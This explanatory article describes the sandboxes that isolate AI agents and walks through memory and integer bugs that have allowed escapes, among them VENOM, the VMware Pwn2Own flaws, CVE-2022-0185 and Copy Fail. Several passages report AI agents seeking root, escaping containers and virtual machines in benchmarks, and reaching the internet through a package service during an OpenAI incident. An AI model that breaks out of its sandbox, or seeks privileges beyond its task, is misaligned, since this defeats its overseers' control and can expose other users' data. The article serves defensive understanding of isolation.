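# Memory and arithmetic bugs in the software that isolates AI models

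## How AI models are isolated, and what memory and arithmetic bugs are

AI models now do much of their work by running code. To fix a program or analyse a spreadsheet, a model writes commands, a computer executes them, and the model reads the output and writes more. Nobody can vet all of those commands in advance, so developers run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that lets the code run while keeping it away from the rest of the machine, other people's data and often the internet. The sandbox is also software, and much of it is written in C and C++, which are fast but let one wrong number make a program write into memory that belongs to something else.

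If a model can run any code inside a sandbox, what is the sandbox made of, and can an arithmetic bug let the model escape?

Most attackers have to break into a machine before they can run anything on it. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) starts with an advantage, because it is given a sandbox in which to run programs. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the agent is already inside, so the remaining question is whether it can get out. It doesn't need bad intentions to try. In the conference talk *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer who works on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, gave the example of an overzealous agent that tries to become root, the most privileged user on a Linux machine, because root would help it finish its task.

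### The layers, from the inside out

A running program can do little on its own beyond arithmetic and using its own memory. To open a file or send data over a network, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs with full privileges on the processor. The kernel code that handles the request then works on values the program supplied. The attack surface is all the code that confined software can reach this way with input it controls, and the isolation boundary is the line that software must not cross. Sandboxes differ mostly in what code lies along that boundary. Bhardwaj's baseline has no sandbox. A server starts the model's program as an ordinary process, which can call on the whole kernel and can also leave other programs on the machine without resources by starting endless copies of itself.

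The innermost layer is the language sandbox, which runs the model's code inside a language runtime. The runtime may be V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) or one for WebAssembly, a compact instruction format for browsers and servers. The code cannot make system calls directly and can use only the functions that the runtime provides. It can still reach the runtime itself, including the compiler, the memory manager and the built-in functions. In V8 these make up a very large body of C++, and a mistake in the compiler can produce machine instructions that lack a safety check. Language sandboxes start fast and cost little, but agents tend to need more than they provide. In Bhardwaj's experience, teams try containers, gVisor or V8 before they discover that their agents need a complete Linux machine.

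A container is a group of processes that the kernel keeps apart from the others. Linux does this with namespaces, which give each group its own view of files, networks and process numbers, and with control groups, which cap its processor time and memory. A filter, seccomp, can also block particular system calls. Docker is the best-known tool for building containers. Two lighter tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, confine a program in a similar way. In all of these, the confined program still makes system calls to the host's kernel, which leaves it, in the words of the gVisor project's introduction for security researchers, "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor's developers offer an alternative to such containers and so have reason to put it starkly, but the claim seems right. Filters reduce the number of system calls a program can make, but the calls they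 allow still reach the host kernel. Filters are also awkward to write for an agent, since nobody knows beforehand which calls its work will need.

gVisor itself puts a second kernel in between. It is an open-source program, in the language Go, that imitates Linux from the point of view of the confined program while running as an ordinary application on the host. When the confined program requests its process number, for instance, gVisor's main component, the Sentry, looks the number up in a table of its own and returns it, and the host kernel never receives the call. Some requests do lead the Sentry to call the host, from a short and fixed list, and a companion process, the Gofer, deals with files. So the confined program reaches the Sentry first, and Go is a memory-safe language, one that checks accesses to memory. To get further, an attacker has to break the Sentry and then break the host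 kernel through the few calls that the Sentry may make. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the project keeps its unsafe code (the parts where the language's memory guarantees are off) in specially named files so that reviewers can find it.

A virtual machine goes further and gives the confined code a complete kernel of its own. The processor lets this guest kernel act with full privileges inside the guest and none on the host. The guest can do most things without the host's involvement, but its disk and network card are software imitations, and when it uses one, control passes to the hypervisor on the host. On Linux, the privileged part of the hypervisor is KVM, a component of the host kernel. The other part, the virtual machine monitor, manages the guest and imitates its devices, and is usually an ordinary process such as QEMU. A program that takes over the guest kernel must still find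 a fault in KVM or the device code to escape the guest.

QEMU, which is written in C, supports many processor types and devices, so there is a lot of device code to look through. Bhardwaj notes that escapes have targeted its devices in the past. *Security Model* adds that some imitated hardware runs in the host kernel for speed and can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the monitor process often has no sandbox around it. The gVisor project nonetheless calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation and objects mainly to their memory use and inefficiency.

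A microVM is a virtual machine with few devices and a small monitor, though its guest can still be a full Linux system. The usual example is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built for its serverless products. It is written in Rust, another memory-safe language, and grew out of crosvm, a monitor that Bhardwaj worked on at Google. Designers can also confine the code behind each device separately, so that the disk code, for example, has no network access. Bhardwaj advises founders to start with microVMs and look elsewhere only if microVMs fail some requirement.

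The host kernel sits below all of this. A container calls it directly, gVisor calls it sparingly, and a microVM depends on it for KVM. Even when a vendor advertises a monitor written in a safe language, part of the boundary is still Linux, which is overwhelmingly written in C.

In every arrangement above, the confined code runs on the real processor, where a program can sometimes infer another program's secrets from small differences in timing. gVisor's developers say they offer no general defence against such side channels and leave them to the host kernel and the chip's firmware. Data can leak even between virtual machines. A processor flaw called L1 terminal fault could expose one virtual machine's data to another that shared the same processor core. Side channels leak data but do not by themselves let code out, and rewriting C in Rust would not prevent them.

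### What AI developers use

Marchand and colleagues report that large cloud providers typically rely on microVMs or gVisor, while much of the open-source agent software, and the tooling that developers run on their own machines, relies on plain Docker. Other sources from 2026 are consistent with this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says Docker is the most common way to isolate an agent's code. It also describes E2B, a commercial service that runs each agent's code in a Firecracker microVM that boots in under 200 milliseconds. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, runs them in Docker or Kubernetes containers or on a cloud container service.

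gVisor is in use at very large scale. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report that the Chinese technology company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. It took more than 74,000 side-by-side runs against ordinary Linux containers, and a series of fixes, before they were satisfied that programs behaved the same in both. That is the price of imitating a kernel.

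Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different isolation layer for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a programming tool on the user's own computer, uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt, which Anthropic's documentation already listed in October 2025. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because Anthropic reasoned that users who cannot read shell commands should not have to approve them. How much a boundary encloses matters as well as its strength. Anthropic warns in *sandbox environments*, a guide for Claude Code users, that the tool's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. Its file tools and any plug-in servers still run directly on the host unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

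Accounts of OpenAI's sandboxes differ. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on that summer's security incident that its research environment had used a separate container for each run, with network limits imposed outside the container. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from the same month, describes the sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". The Stack, a technology news site, took Bhardwaj's July 1 talk to mean that the company had chosen microVMs. These accounts can all be true, since a container can run inside a virtual machine, and the technical report mentions a "parent virtual machine" around one sandbox. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code from models, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the demand for stronger isolation to software that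 a model's output could compromise.

The boundary that isolates an AI model therefore varies with the setup. For someone running an open-source agent in Docker on a workstation, the concern is a bug in the Linux kernel or the container software. For a laboratory using microVMs, it is a bug in KVM or in one of the few emulated devices.

### The bugs

C and C++ let a program compute a memory address and read or write there, and by default nothing checks that the program should be using that address. Most kernels and hypervisors are written in C, which gVisor's developers give as part of the reason exploitable bugs in them are common. A memory-safety bug is any fault that lets a program read or write memory it should not, and a few kinds recur often.

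An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside a buffer, which is a block of memory reserved for some data. If the buffer holds 100 bytes and the program writes 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory and can corrupt it. An out-of-bounds read can leak a secret.

In a use-after-free, the program frees a block of memory but keeps its address and later uses that address to access the block. By then the memory manager may have assigned the block to another part of the program, in which case two parts use the same bytes for different purposes.

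Type confusion means handling a piece of data as the wrong kind of thing. For example, a program might treat a user-supplied number as a memory address and access the memory there. Language runtimes are prone to this because, in JavaScript for instance, a variable can hold a number and later a complicated object.

Integer overflow starts in arithmetic. Computers store most whole numbers in a fixed width. An unsigned 32-bit number, the kind that cannot be negative, runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and a result above that wraps round to the bottom, like a car's odometer. Suppose a 32-bit program has to store 1,073,741,825 items of 4 bytes each:

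- It multiplies the two numbers to find how much memory it needs. The true answer is 4,294,967,300 bytes.
- There are 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit values, and the answer is 4 more than that. The program is left with the number 4.
- It requests 4 bytes and gets them. Nothing has gone wrong as far as any error message is concerned.
- It begins to copy the items in. The first one fits. The second lands outside the buffer, and so does every item after it.

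The overflow did no harm until the program used the result as a size and wrote out of bounds. Underflow is the opposite error, in which a result falls below the smallest value the number's type can hold. For example, subtracting a 16-byte header from a message whose stated length is 10 bytes should give −6, but an unsigned 32-bit number cannot be negative, so the result is 4,294,967,290. A program that then copies "the rest of the message" tries to copy about four gigabytes. The fix for either error is usually a line or two of code that checks the numbers first.

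Modern computers mostly work with 64-bit numbers, which can easily hold the result of the multiplication above. But file formats, network protocols and device interfaces still fix many lengths at 32 or 16 bits, so numbers can still wrap. They can also wrap in safe languages. Go wraps silently, and so does Rust in ordinary release builds unless the programmer asks for a check. But both languages check each position in a buffer against the buffer's real length before using it, so outside unsafe code the program in the example would stop with an error at the second item.

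Some famous bugs don't fit neatly into this scheme. Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that gVisor's developers use as their example of an attack through ordinary system calls, was a timing bug. If two operations happened in the right order, a program could gain control of a page of memory that belonged to the system. In a logic flaw, the program runs exactly as written and every memory access is legitimate, but the code allows something it should forbid.

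### Where the bug sits, and what comes of it

If the multiplication error is in an image library that the model uses inside its sandbox, the model might be able to use a malformed image to make the library run code of the model's choosing. This gains the model little, because it can already run its own code in the sandbox. If the same error is in the host software that imitates the guest's disk, the model might be able to run code on the host, next to other people's sandboxes and possibly next to credentials or the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

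The same bug can even change places without anyone touching it. A flaw in the Linux kernel is a flaw in the boundary when the sandbox is a container. When the sandbox is a virtual machine with Linux inside, the flaw in the guest's copy of the kernel is inside the box, and exploiting it yields control of a guest that the model was free to use anyway. (This is a little too neat. Control of the guest kernel gives a program much freer access to the imitated devices, so an inner bug can be a first step towards an outer one.)

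Reports about AI and security often confuse a flaw, a crash and a working exploit. A flaw is a mistake in the code. It may be in a part that no outsider can reach, or need conditions that never arise. A crash is one visible sign of a flaw. If the program in the example copied a billion items into a 4-byte buffer, it would soon touch memory that the operating system had never assigned to it, and the system would kill it. Such a crash is a nuisance, and it affects everyone on the host if it takes the host down, but it doesn't mean that anything has escaped.

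A working exploit is input that uses a flaw to do something an attacker wants. *Security Model* defines it as taking advantage of a bug to gain privileges, reach protected data or disrupt services, so a dependable crash counts. For isolation, a narrower sense is more useful, in which the confined program runs code or reads data outside the boundary. Turning a crash into that kind of exploit can be hard. The memory just past the buffer may be unused padding, or it may hold an address that the program is about to follow. The attacker has to bring about the useful case reliably, often despite mitigations, which are defences that leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit. Against gVisor, even one good exploit is not enough. The number of flaws, or of crashes found by automated testing, is therefore a poor guide to the number of ways to escape, though crashes become easier to turn into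 exploits as models get better at writing them.

### What is the weak point?

One claim is that memory and integer bugs are the weak point of AI isolation. This is plausible because the boundary contains a lot of C code, and the confined model is now good at finding bugs and can try any input until its budget runs out. Bhardwaj says one reason to want more separation than gVisor provides is that models are getting better at chaining exploits.

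The competing view is that configuration, network paths and logic flaws matter more than memory and arithmetic bugs. Anthropic comes close to saying this. It writes that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while a network proxy it built itself failed, and it concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. The Stack drew a similar lesson from the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software packages. OpenAI's later technical report complicates that lesson slightly, because one agent had already gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox before it went out through the package service.

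Marchand and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They built 18 container escapes from known weaknesses, ranging from careless settings to kernel flaws, and had models attempt them inside an outer virtual machine. In the first round, the large models easily escaped through common misconfigurations. The best two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of middle difficulty, and no model solved any of the hardest. Claude Mythos Preview, which came out within two months of the paper's first publication, then saturated the benchmark. This weakens the first round's apparent support for worrying about configuration first, because the greater difficulty of kernel flaws was reassuring only briefly. The test also used only known flaws and left out hypervisor escapes, which limits what can be concluded from it about a well-maintained microVM.

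The record of incidents can also mislead because an attacker, human or model, takes the easiest way out. If a sandbox has a leaky proxy, nobody needs to attack the hypervisor, so the hypervisor's clean record is only weak evidence of how well it would withstand attack once the proxy was fixed. OpenAI's tests of autumn 2026 bear on this problem. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), agents instructed to break out, some of them with source code to study, combined software vulnerabilities to escape lightweight virtual machines and run code on the hosts. But "software vulnerabilities" covers logic flaws as well as memory bugs, so deciding between the two claims requires examining the root cause of each case.

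## Hypervisor escapes through imitated devices: VENOM and VMware's 2025 flaws

Virtual machines are the strongest isolation commonly used for AI agents. The escapes researchers have demonstrated tend to exploit flaws in the code that imitates hardware devices.

An operating system such as Linux or Windows uses drivers, programs that each operate one kind of hardware, and it can do little without a disk, a network card and perhaps a display for them to operate. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor imitates these devices. When a program in the guest reads a file, for example, the guest's disk driver writes a command and a few numbers to the address where a physical machine would have its disk controller. The processor pauses the guest. Device code on the host then reads the command, finds the matching part of the file that stands in for the disk, copies the data into the guest's memory and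 lets the guest resume.

Every such command contains numbers that come from the guest. A disk request gives a starting position and an amount, a network request gives the location and length of each piece of a packet, and a display request gives a width and a height. Normal drivers send sensible values, but a program that controls the guest can bypass the driver and send any values. An imitated controller is a program on the host, usually written in C, and a nonsensical command can make it overwrite its own memory. The same command sent to a physical floppy controller would at worst make the chip malfunction.

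Some imitated devices copy real hardware so that old systems can use them unchanged. Others, such as VMware's VMXNET3 network adapter, exist only as software, and guests need special drivers for them. Researchers have found serious flaws in both kinds.

### VENOM

QEMU's imitated floppy-disk controller dates from 2004. In 2015, Jason Geffner, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, found a flaw in it and named it VENOM (CVE-2015-3456 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise* quotes CrowdStrike as saying the flaw had been there since the controller's first version.

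*VENOM (CVE-2015-3456)* (Geffner, 2015) explains that the controller code stored incoming bytes from the guest in a 512-byte buffer, using an index that rose by one with each byte. Once a command and its parameters were complete, the code carried out the command and reset the index to zero. The code never compared the index with 512, so only this reset kept the writes inside the buffer. The reset was immediate for 30 of the controller's 32 commands, but one of the other two delayed it by 20 milliseconds, and the other could finish without it. In either case, the guest could keep sending bytes until the index passed the end of the buffer.

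VENOM is a memory-safety bug but not an integer overflow. The index always held the correct count, so a wider integer type would not have prevented the bug. Bounds checks in Go or Rust would have stopped the program at the 513th byte, and the guest would only have crashed its own virtual machine.

Several products had the bug because they shared the code. Geffner listed Xen, KVM, VirtualBox and QEMU's own client as affected. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, warned that products that had borrowed only the floppy code were vulnerable too. VMware, Microsoft's Hyper-V and the emulator Bochs were not vulnerable.

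Guests were vulnerable even if their configuration included no floppy drive, so administrators could not rule out the flaw by checking the configuration. The drive and its controller are separate parts, and Red Hat's *VENOM* explains that QEMU set up the controller for every x86 guest, whatever the configuration, and that administrators could not remove or disable it. In a note accompanying Dunlap (2015), *Xen Security Advisory 133 (CVE-2015-3456)*, the Xen developer George Dunlap wrote that Xen tried to turn the floppy off by default, but a separate bug in QEMU left enough of it working for an attacker to use.

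VENOM received somewhat more attention than the evidence supported. A successful attacker would gain the privileges of the QEMU process on the host, which in the worst case meant root. But Matousek (2015), in *VENOM, don't get bitten*, on Red Hat's security blog, said only that the company believed code execution was possible and had not yet seen a working demonstration. On the mailing list where Geffner announced the flaw, the security researcher known as Solar Designer complained that part of the announcement was pure PR and that people were wondering whether it was hype. Geffner posted a technical explanation the next day, which showed that a guest could write outside the buffer but not that anyone had used this to escape.

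CrowdStrike told Linux distributors privately on 30 April, and the fixes came out with the public announcement on 13 May. After installing the fix, administrators also had to power each guest off completely and start it again, or move it to another host. Red Hat warned that a guest that only restarted would keep running on the old copy of QEMU.

### VMware's 2025 flaws

VMware, which Broadcom owns, escaped VENOM because it did not use QEMU's floppy code, but its own devices had comparable problems. Its main hypervisor, ESXi, runs directly on a server. Workstation and Fusion are applications that run virtual machines on an ordinary computer. On 15 July 2025, Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0013* (2025) announced fixes for four flaws across these products:

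- An integer overflow in VMXNET3, the network adapter, let an administrator of the guest run code on the host.
- An integer underflow in VMCI, a channel for communication with virtual machines, led to an out-of-bounds write.
- A buffer overflow in PVSCSI, a disk controller, also led to an out-of-bounds write. On ESXi it was exploitable only in configurations that Broadcom does not support.
- vSockets, another communication channel, used memory before giving it a value, which could leak data.

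The advisory does not identify which number wrapped around in either arithmetic flaw, so readers cannot work out from it how those flaws happened, as they can with VENOM. It offers no workaround for any of the four flaws.

Most of these flaws came to light at Pwn2Own, a contest in which the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, pays researchers to demonstrate exploits for unknown flaws. At the Berlin contest in May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore company STARLabs used a single integer overflow in VMXNET3 to break out of ESXi. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, called this a first in the contest's history and put the prize at $150,000. VMware (2025) gave the prize as $180,000, but Childs's figure is probably right because it comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which paid the prize. A day later, Corentin Bayet of Reverse Tactics exploited ESXi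 with two flaws. Childs described the main one as an integer overflow, while Broadcom credits Bayet with the underflow in VMCI. Both descriptions refer to an arithmetic error in code that serves the guest.

Bayet's result also raises the question of what counts as an escape. The contest recorded a success against ESXi, but Broadcom says that an attacker who exploits the underflow there ends up inside a sandbox around VMX, the host process that runs the virtual machine. On Workstation and Fusion, the same flaw may let the attacker run code on the host computer. Broadcom therefore scored it 8.4 out of 10 on ESXi and 9.3 on the other two. The published formulas behind the two scores differ only in the entry that records whether the damage extends beyond the component that has the flaw. Broadcom mentions no such containment for the overflow in VMXNET3, which it scored 9.3 on every affected product.

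### The contest a year later

Thach returned to Berlin in May 2026 and broke out of ESXi again. This time the exploit also ran code in a second virtual machine on the same host, which earned a bonus and brought the prize to $200,000, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. The flaw was again in VMXNET3, whose code evidently still had bugs after the previous year's overflow was fixed. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026) calls the new flaw an out-of-bounds write and lists ESX 9.0 (the shortened name for ESXi) among the affected versions, though the earlier overflow had not affected that version.

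The successful escapes from virtual machines at the two contests were these:

| Contest | Product | Flaw | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | VirtualBox | Integer overflow | $40,000 |
| 2025 | VirtualBox | Out-of-bounds write | $40,000 |
| 2025 | ESXi | Integer overflow | $150,000 |
| 2025 | ESXi | Integer underflow and uninitialised memory | $112,500 |
| 2025 | Workstation | Buffer overflow | $80,000 |
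| 2025 | Not named in the results | Timing flaw, with a separate Windows flaw | $70,000 |
| 2026 | ESXi | Out-of-bounds write | $200,000 |

The drop from six escapes to one is weak evidence that hypervisors had become much safer, because VirtualBox was no longer a target in 2026 and, as VMware (2026) notes, the organisers had also dropped Workstation. Escapes from ESXi alone fell from two to one, and a second attempt in 2026 failed. The results list no attempts on KVM, Hyper-V or the microVM monitor Firecracker, although the Zero Day Initiative offered $50,000, $250,000 and $100,000 for them respectively. They may be hard to break, or a researcher with a KVM escape may have had a better use for it than claiming a $50,000 prize. The rules also excluded some devices, including 3D graphics acceleration, so the contest did not test them.

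Six of the seven escapes used memory or arithmetic bugs, and the seventh used a timing bug. None relied on a careless setting. The contest is a biased sample because it tests products in working order and requires entrants to run code of their choice, which memory bugs are well suited to. Logic flaws can also meet that requirement. At the same event in 2026, Childs reports, the researcher Orange Tsai escaped the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser with four logic flaws. The results still support the claim that low-level bugs are the weak point, at least for hypervisors that are soundly configured.

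Flaws of this kind have also kept appearing outside the contest's target list. ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Patches Critical VM Escape Vulnerability in VMware Workstation and Fusion* (September 2026) reported two more flaws that could let code in a guest run on the host.

### Old code and unchecked numbers

In both VENOM and the VMware flaws, device code used a number that the guest had supplied or could influence to decide where to write, without first checking that the write would fit. In VENOM, the number was an index that the guest could raise one byte at a time. Broadcom confirms that the VMCI underflow led to an out-of-bounds write. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the 2026 flaw to a failure to properly validate data from the guest, which allowed a write past the end of an array.

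Age may be a common factor in these flaws, though it is better documented for VENOM, which sat in public source code for eleven years. The VMXNET3 overflow goes back at least to ESXi 7.0, released in 2020, but Broadcom does not say when it first appeared. Old device code gets little attention once it works, and finding VENOM mostly required someone willing to read a floppy controller's code closely. Such close reading now takes little effort, and an AI agent has since found further flaws in QEMU in a test by the security company Trail of Bits.

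VENOM let attackers in through a device nobody uses, but the network adapter is VMware's default and most widely used, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. Heavy use evidently did not expose the adapter's overflow, perhaps because millions of correctly working drivers all send it similar, valid numbers.

All of these attacks also require control of the guest. VENOM required root on Linux guests, but almost any user on a Windows guest could exploit it. Broadcom's advisories for the VMware flaws specify administrative privileges. This requirement is an obstacle in an ordinary data centre, and Red Hat suggested withholding administrator rights from untrusted users as a workaround. It is a much smaller obstacle for an AI agent whose developers have given it a whole virtual machine, often so that it can install software and change the system freely.

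Repairs also take time. Broadcom released its fix 60 days after Thach's first demonstration and 74 days after the second. The details stayed private in the meantime, but secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the same flaw, and sometimes somebody does. Bayet lost part of his prize because one of the two flaws was already known, and Broadcom credits Bayet and a researcher at another company, Theori, with independently reporting the vSockets leak.

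### Removing devices and confining the monitor

Removing the floppy controller's code from QEMU would have prevented VENOM entirely, with almost no loss to anyone running modern guests. Changing the configuration was not enough, because guests without a floppy drive were still vulnerable and Xen's attempt to turn the floppy off failed. MicroVMs take the more thorough approach of removing device code.

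Removing devices helps less against the VMware flaws. Broadcom says that other network adapters did not have the VMXNET3 bugs, so a guest with a different adapter, or none, would have been safe from them. But an agent that needs a network needs some adapter, and the replacement's code could have bugs too. Even an agent with no network needs a channel to receive commands and return results, and that channel is also a device. Two of the four flaws in the 2025 advisory were in channels of roughly this sort.

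The other defence is to assume that the device code will fail and give the process that runs it very little power. In 2015, Xen administrators could already run QEMU in its own small virtual machine, called a stubdomain. Xen Project's *Privilege escalation via emulated floppy disk drive* (2015) says that an attacker using VENOM would then have taken over only that machine. Stubdomains were not the default, and they worked only with an older version of QEMU. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) describes a lighter arrangement for guests run through the management tool libvirt, in which QEMU ran as a separate user under a profile that limited what it could access on the host. The sandbox around VMX on ESXi serves the same purpose, and it made the VMCI underflow less severe there than on Workstation.

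An attacker who takes over a confined monitor needs a second flaw to get any further. Confinement fails when the device code is part of the hypervisor itself. The Zero Day Initiative says the 2026 flaw in VMXNET3 let an attacker run code "in the context of the hypervisor", and at that level there is no monitor process to confine. On Linux, confinement is limited because QEMU still has to make system calls, and the kernel that handles them also enforces the confinement.

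## A container escape through an integer underflow in the Linux kernel

Programs in a container call the host's kernel directly instead of going through emulated devices, and all the containers on a machine share that kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, through which programs can reach code for file systems, network protocols, encryption and much else. The kernel also keeps the containers apart, so a serious flaw in any kernel code that a confined program can reach is a flaw in the isolation boundary. In January 2022, researchers showed that one faulty subtraction in the code that sets up file systems (CVE-2022-0185) was enough to escape a container.

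### The length check

When a program asks Linux to attach a file system, it can supply options, such as making the files read-only. For older file system types, the kernel collects these options as text in a single page of memory, normally 4,096 bytes. Before adding an option, it checks that the option will fit. *Linux kernel* (Will, 2022), a post by William Liu to a security mailing list, explains the flaw in this check. The kernel subtracted 2 and the number of bytes already used from the page size, and rejected the new option only if it was longer than the result.

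Suppose that the page is only 100 bytes long and that the kernel calculates with unsigned 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255:

- With 60 bytes used, the kernel works out 100 − 2 − 60 = 38. A new option of 50 bytes is longer than that, so the kernel rejects it.
- With 99 bytes used, the answer should be −1, which wraps round to 255. The 50-byte option is shorter than 255, so the kernel accepts it, although the page has one byte left.

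In the real kernel, the subtraction underflowed once the options had filled 4,095 bytes. The wrapped result was so large that no option could exceed it, and the kernel then wrote past the end of the page.

The fix changed one line so that the kernel adds the bytes already used, the length of the new option and 2, and rejects the option if the total is more than a page. The total can't fall below zero because the kernel is only adding small positive numbers. In the small example, the total is 151, which is more than the page size of 100, so the kernel rejects the option.

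*CVE-2022-0185 kernel*, Red Hat's record of the flaw (Rehak, 2022), calls it a heap-based buffer overflow, which is the effect of the bug. The heap is the memory that a program or kernel hands out in blocks on request. The vulnerability database GCVE files the flaw under its cause, integer overflow or wraparound.

### Discovery and repair

Liu found the bug with Jamie Hill-Daniel, and their group wrote working exploits for Ubuntu and for containers on Google's hardened version of Linux. Google was paying for such exploits at the time, and Vela (2022), in *Roses are red, Violets are blue 💙 Giving leets more sweets*, reported that it had paid more than $175,000 for nine submissions in three months. CVE-2022-0185 was one of three flaws from that batch that were already public, and Syzkaller, an automated kernel tester, had found all three first. Maintainers had fixed two of them before the researchers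 reported them. The third, still unfixed when the researchers reported it, was probably CVE-2022-0185, since its fix dates from 18 January, five days after Red Hat opened its record of the bug.

The faulty check entered Linux with version 5.1, in 2019. Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-1934* (2022) lists repaired releases in four of the kernel's version series, from 5.4.173 to 5.16.2. Red Hat shipped its first update the day after the announcement, and Google began rolling out repaired versions to its container service on 2 February. In August 2024, 31 months after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the flaw as exploited, according to GCVE's record, so some machines had evidently not been updated.

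### User namespaces and system-call filters

The faulty code required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, one of the broadest of the capabilities into which Linux divides root's powers, so an ordinary user should not have been able to reach it. But an ordinary user could do so by creating a user namespace, which gives a group of processes its own list of users. Someone with no special rights on the machine can be the administrator of a namespace they create, and that local status was enough to pass the kernel's check. User namespaces improve isolation by letting people run containers without real root, but they had also exposed more of the kernel to ordinary users.

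A system-call filter could block this route. Docker's default filter allows a list of approved calls and blocks about 44 of the 300 or more that exist, including the one that creates new namespaces.

Whether a container had such a filter depended on who was running it. Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers across many machines, left the filter off by default so that existing software would keep working. Kubernetes (2021) acknowledged that this made workloads more likely to run without a filter. The same container could therefore be safe on a developer's laptop but exposed in a data centre. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* record that the filter automatically protected customers of Autopilot, the more managed version of Google's Kubernetes service. Customers of the other version, Standard, were protected only if they had turned the filter on themselves.

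Unit 42 (2022), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted three recent kernel flaws that allowed container escapes. A filter combined with AppArmor or SELinux (two systems that restrict what each program may access) was enough to stop all three escapes. By early 2022, Google was already offering an extra $20,000 for exploits that worked without user namespaces.

### Writing to files that a user may only read

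Linux keeps recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache, so that programs don't have to wait for the disk. Containers on the same host share this cache. Three well-known flaws let ordinary users change the cached copy of a file they were only allowed to read. A user who can change the cached copy of a privileged program can take over the machine. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* puts the three flaws in a single class.

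Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), from March 2022, was an initialisation error. When the kernel reused a record describing data in a pipe (a channel between two programs), it did not clear one of the record's flags. The leftover flag could mark a file's cached page as writable.

The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026. The vulnerability came from a 2017 change meant to make an encryption module more efficient by having it work in place, writing its output over its input, which could be a cached file. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* explains that a user could reliably make the kernel write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file. The kernel did not mark the page as changed, so the file on disk stayed the same and tools that check files for tampering found nothing. The fix mostly undid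 the 2017 change, because working in place had brought no benefit, according to the kernel developers' note in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026).

(CERT/CC gives 4.17 as the first affected version, but Arch Linux's *CVE-2026-31431 log* gives 4.14, and that is more likely to be right. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, lists a repair for Ubuntu's 4.15 kernel.)

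The usual filters did not stop Copy Fail. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the default Kubernetes profile and Kubernetes' "Restricted" security standard both allowed the call it uses. Google's Autopilot customers, whom the filter had protected in 2022, were exposed this time. After the disclosure, Docker changed its default filter to block the kernel's encryption interface, which works. People who write filters have to guess which parts of the kernel will turn out to be dangerous, and few people would have guessed encryption.

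Taeyang Lee of Theori found Copy Fail using the company's AI-based code analyser, Xint Code. The Linux support company Tiger Computing says the tool reportedly took about an hour to find a flaw that human review and automated testing had missed for roughly nine years. Testing tools such as Syzkaller mainly detect crashes and other signs of corrupted memory, which Copy Fail need not produce.

The developers of the main Linux kernel committed the fix on 1 April, four weeks before the flaw was disclosed. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) warned that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel by the time the flaw and a working exploit were public. During those four weeks, almost nobody had the fix, but anyone who read the kernel's public changes closely could have worked out the flaw.

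### Dirty Frag

Eight days after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, also with a working exploit. Official patches did not yet exist, according to the University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026). Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in networking code. One is in the support for ESP, a protocol for encrypted connections between networks, and the other is in RxRPC, which serves AFS, a distributed file system. In both, the kernel mishandled memory that network data shared with something else. Ubuntu's *USN-8389-1* (2026) calls the cause a logic flaw.

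Switching off the encryption module in response to Copy Fail did not protect against Dirty Frag, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The default filter blocked one of Dirty Frag's two flaws, the ESP flaw, which Google Cloud says required a new namespace that the filter forbids. The RxRPC flaw did not need a new namespace. Google's own version of Linux was not vulnerable to it because it had been built without RxRPC, but Google's customers who ran Ubuntu were vulnerable. As with VENOM's floppy controller, leaving out rarely used code was the more dependable protection.

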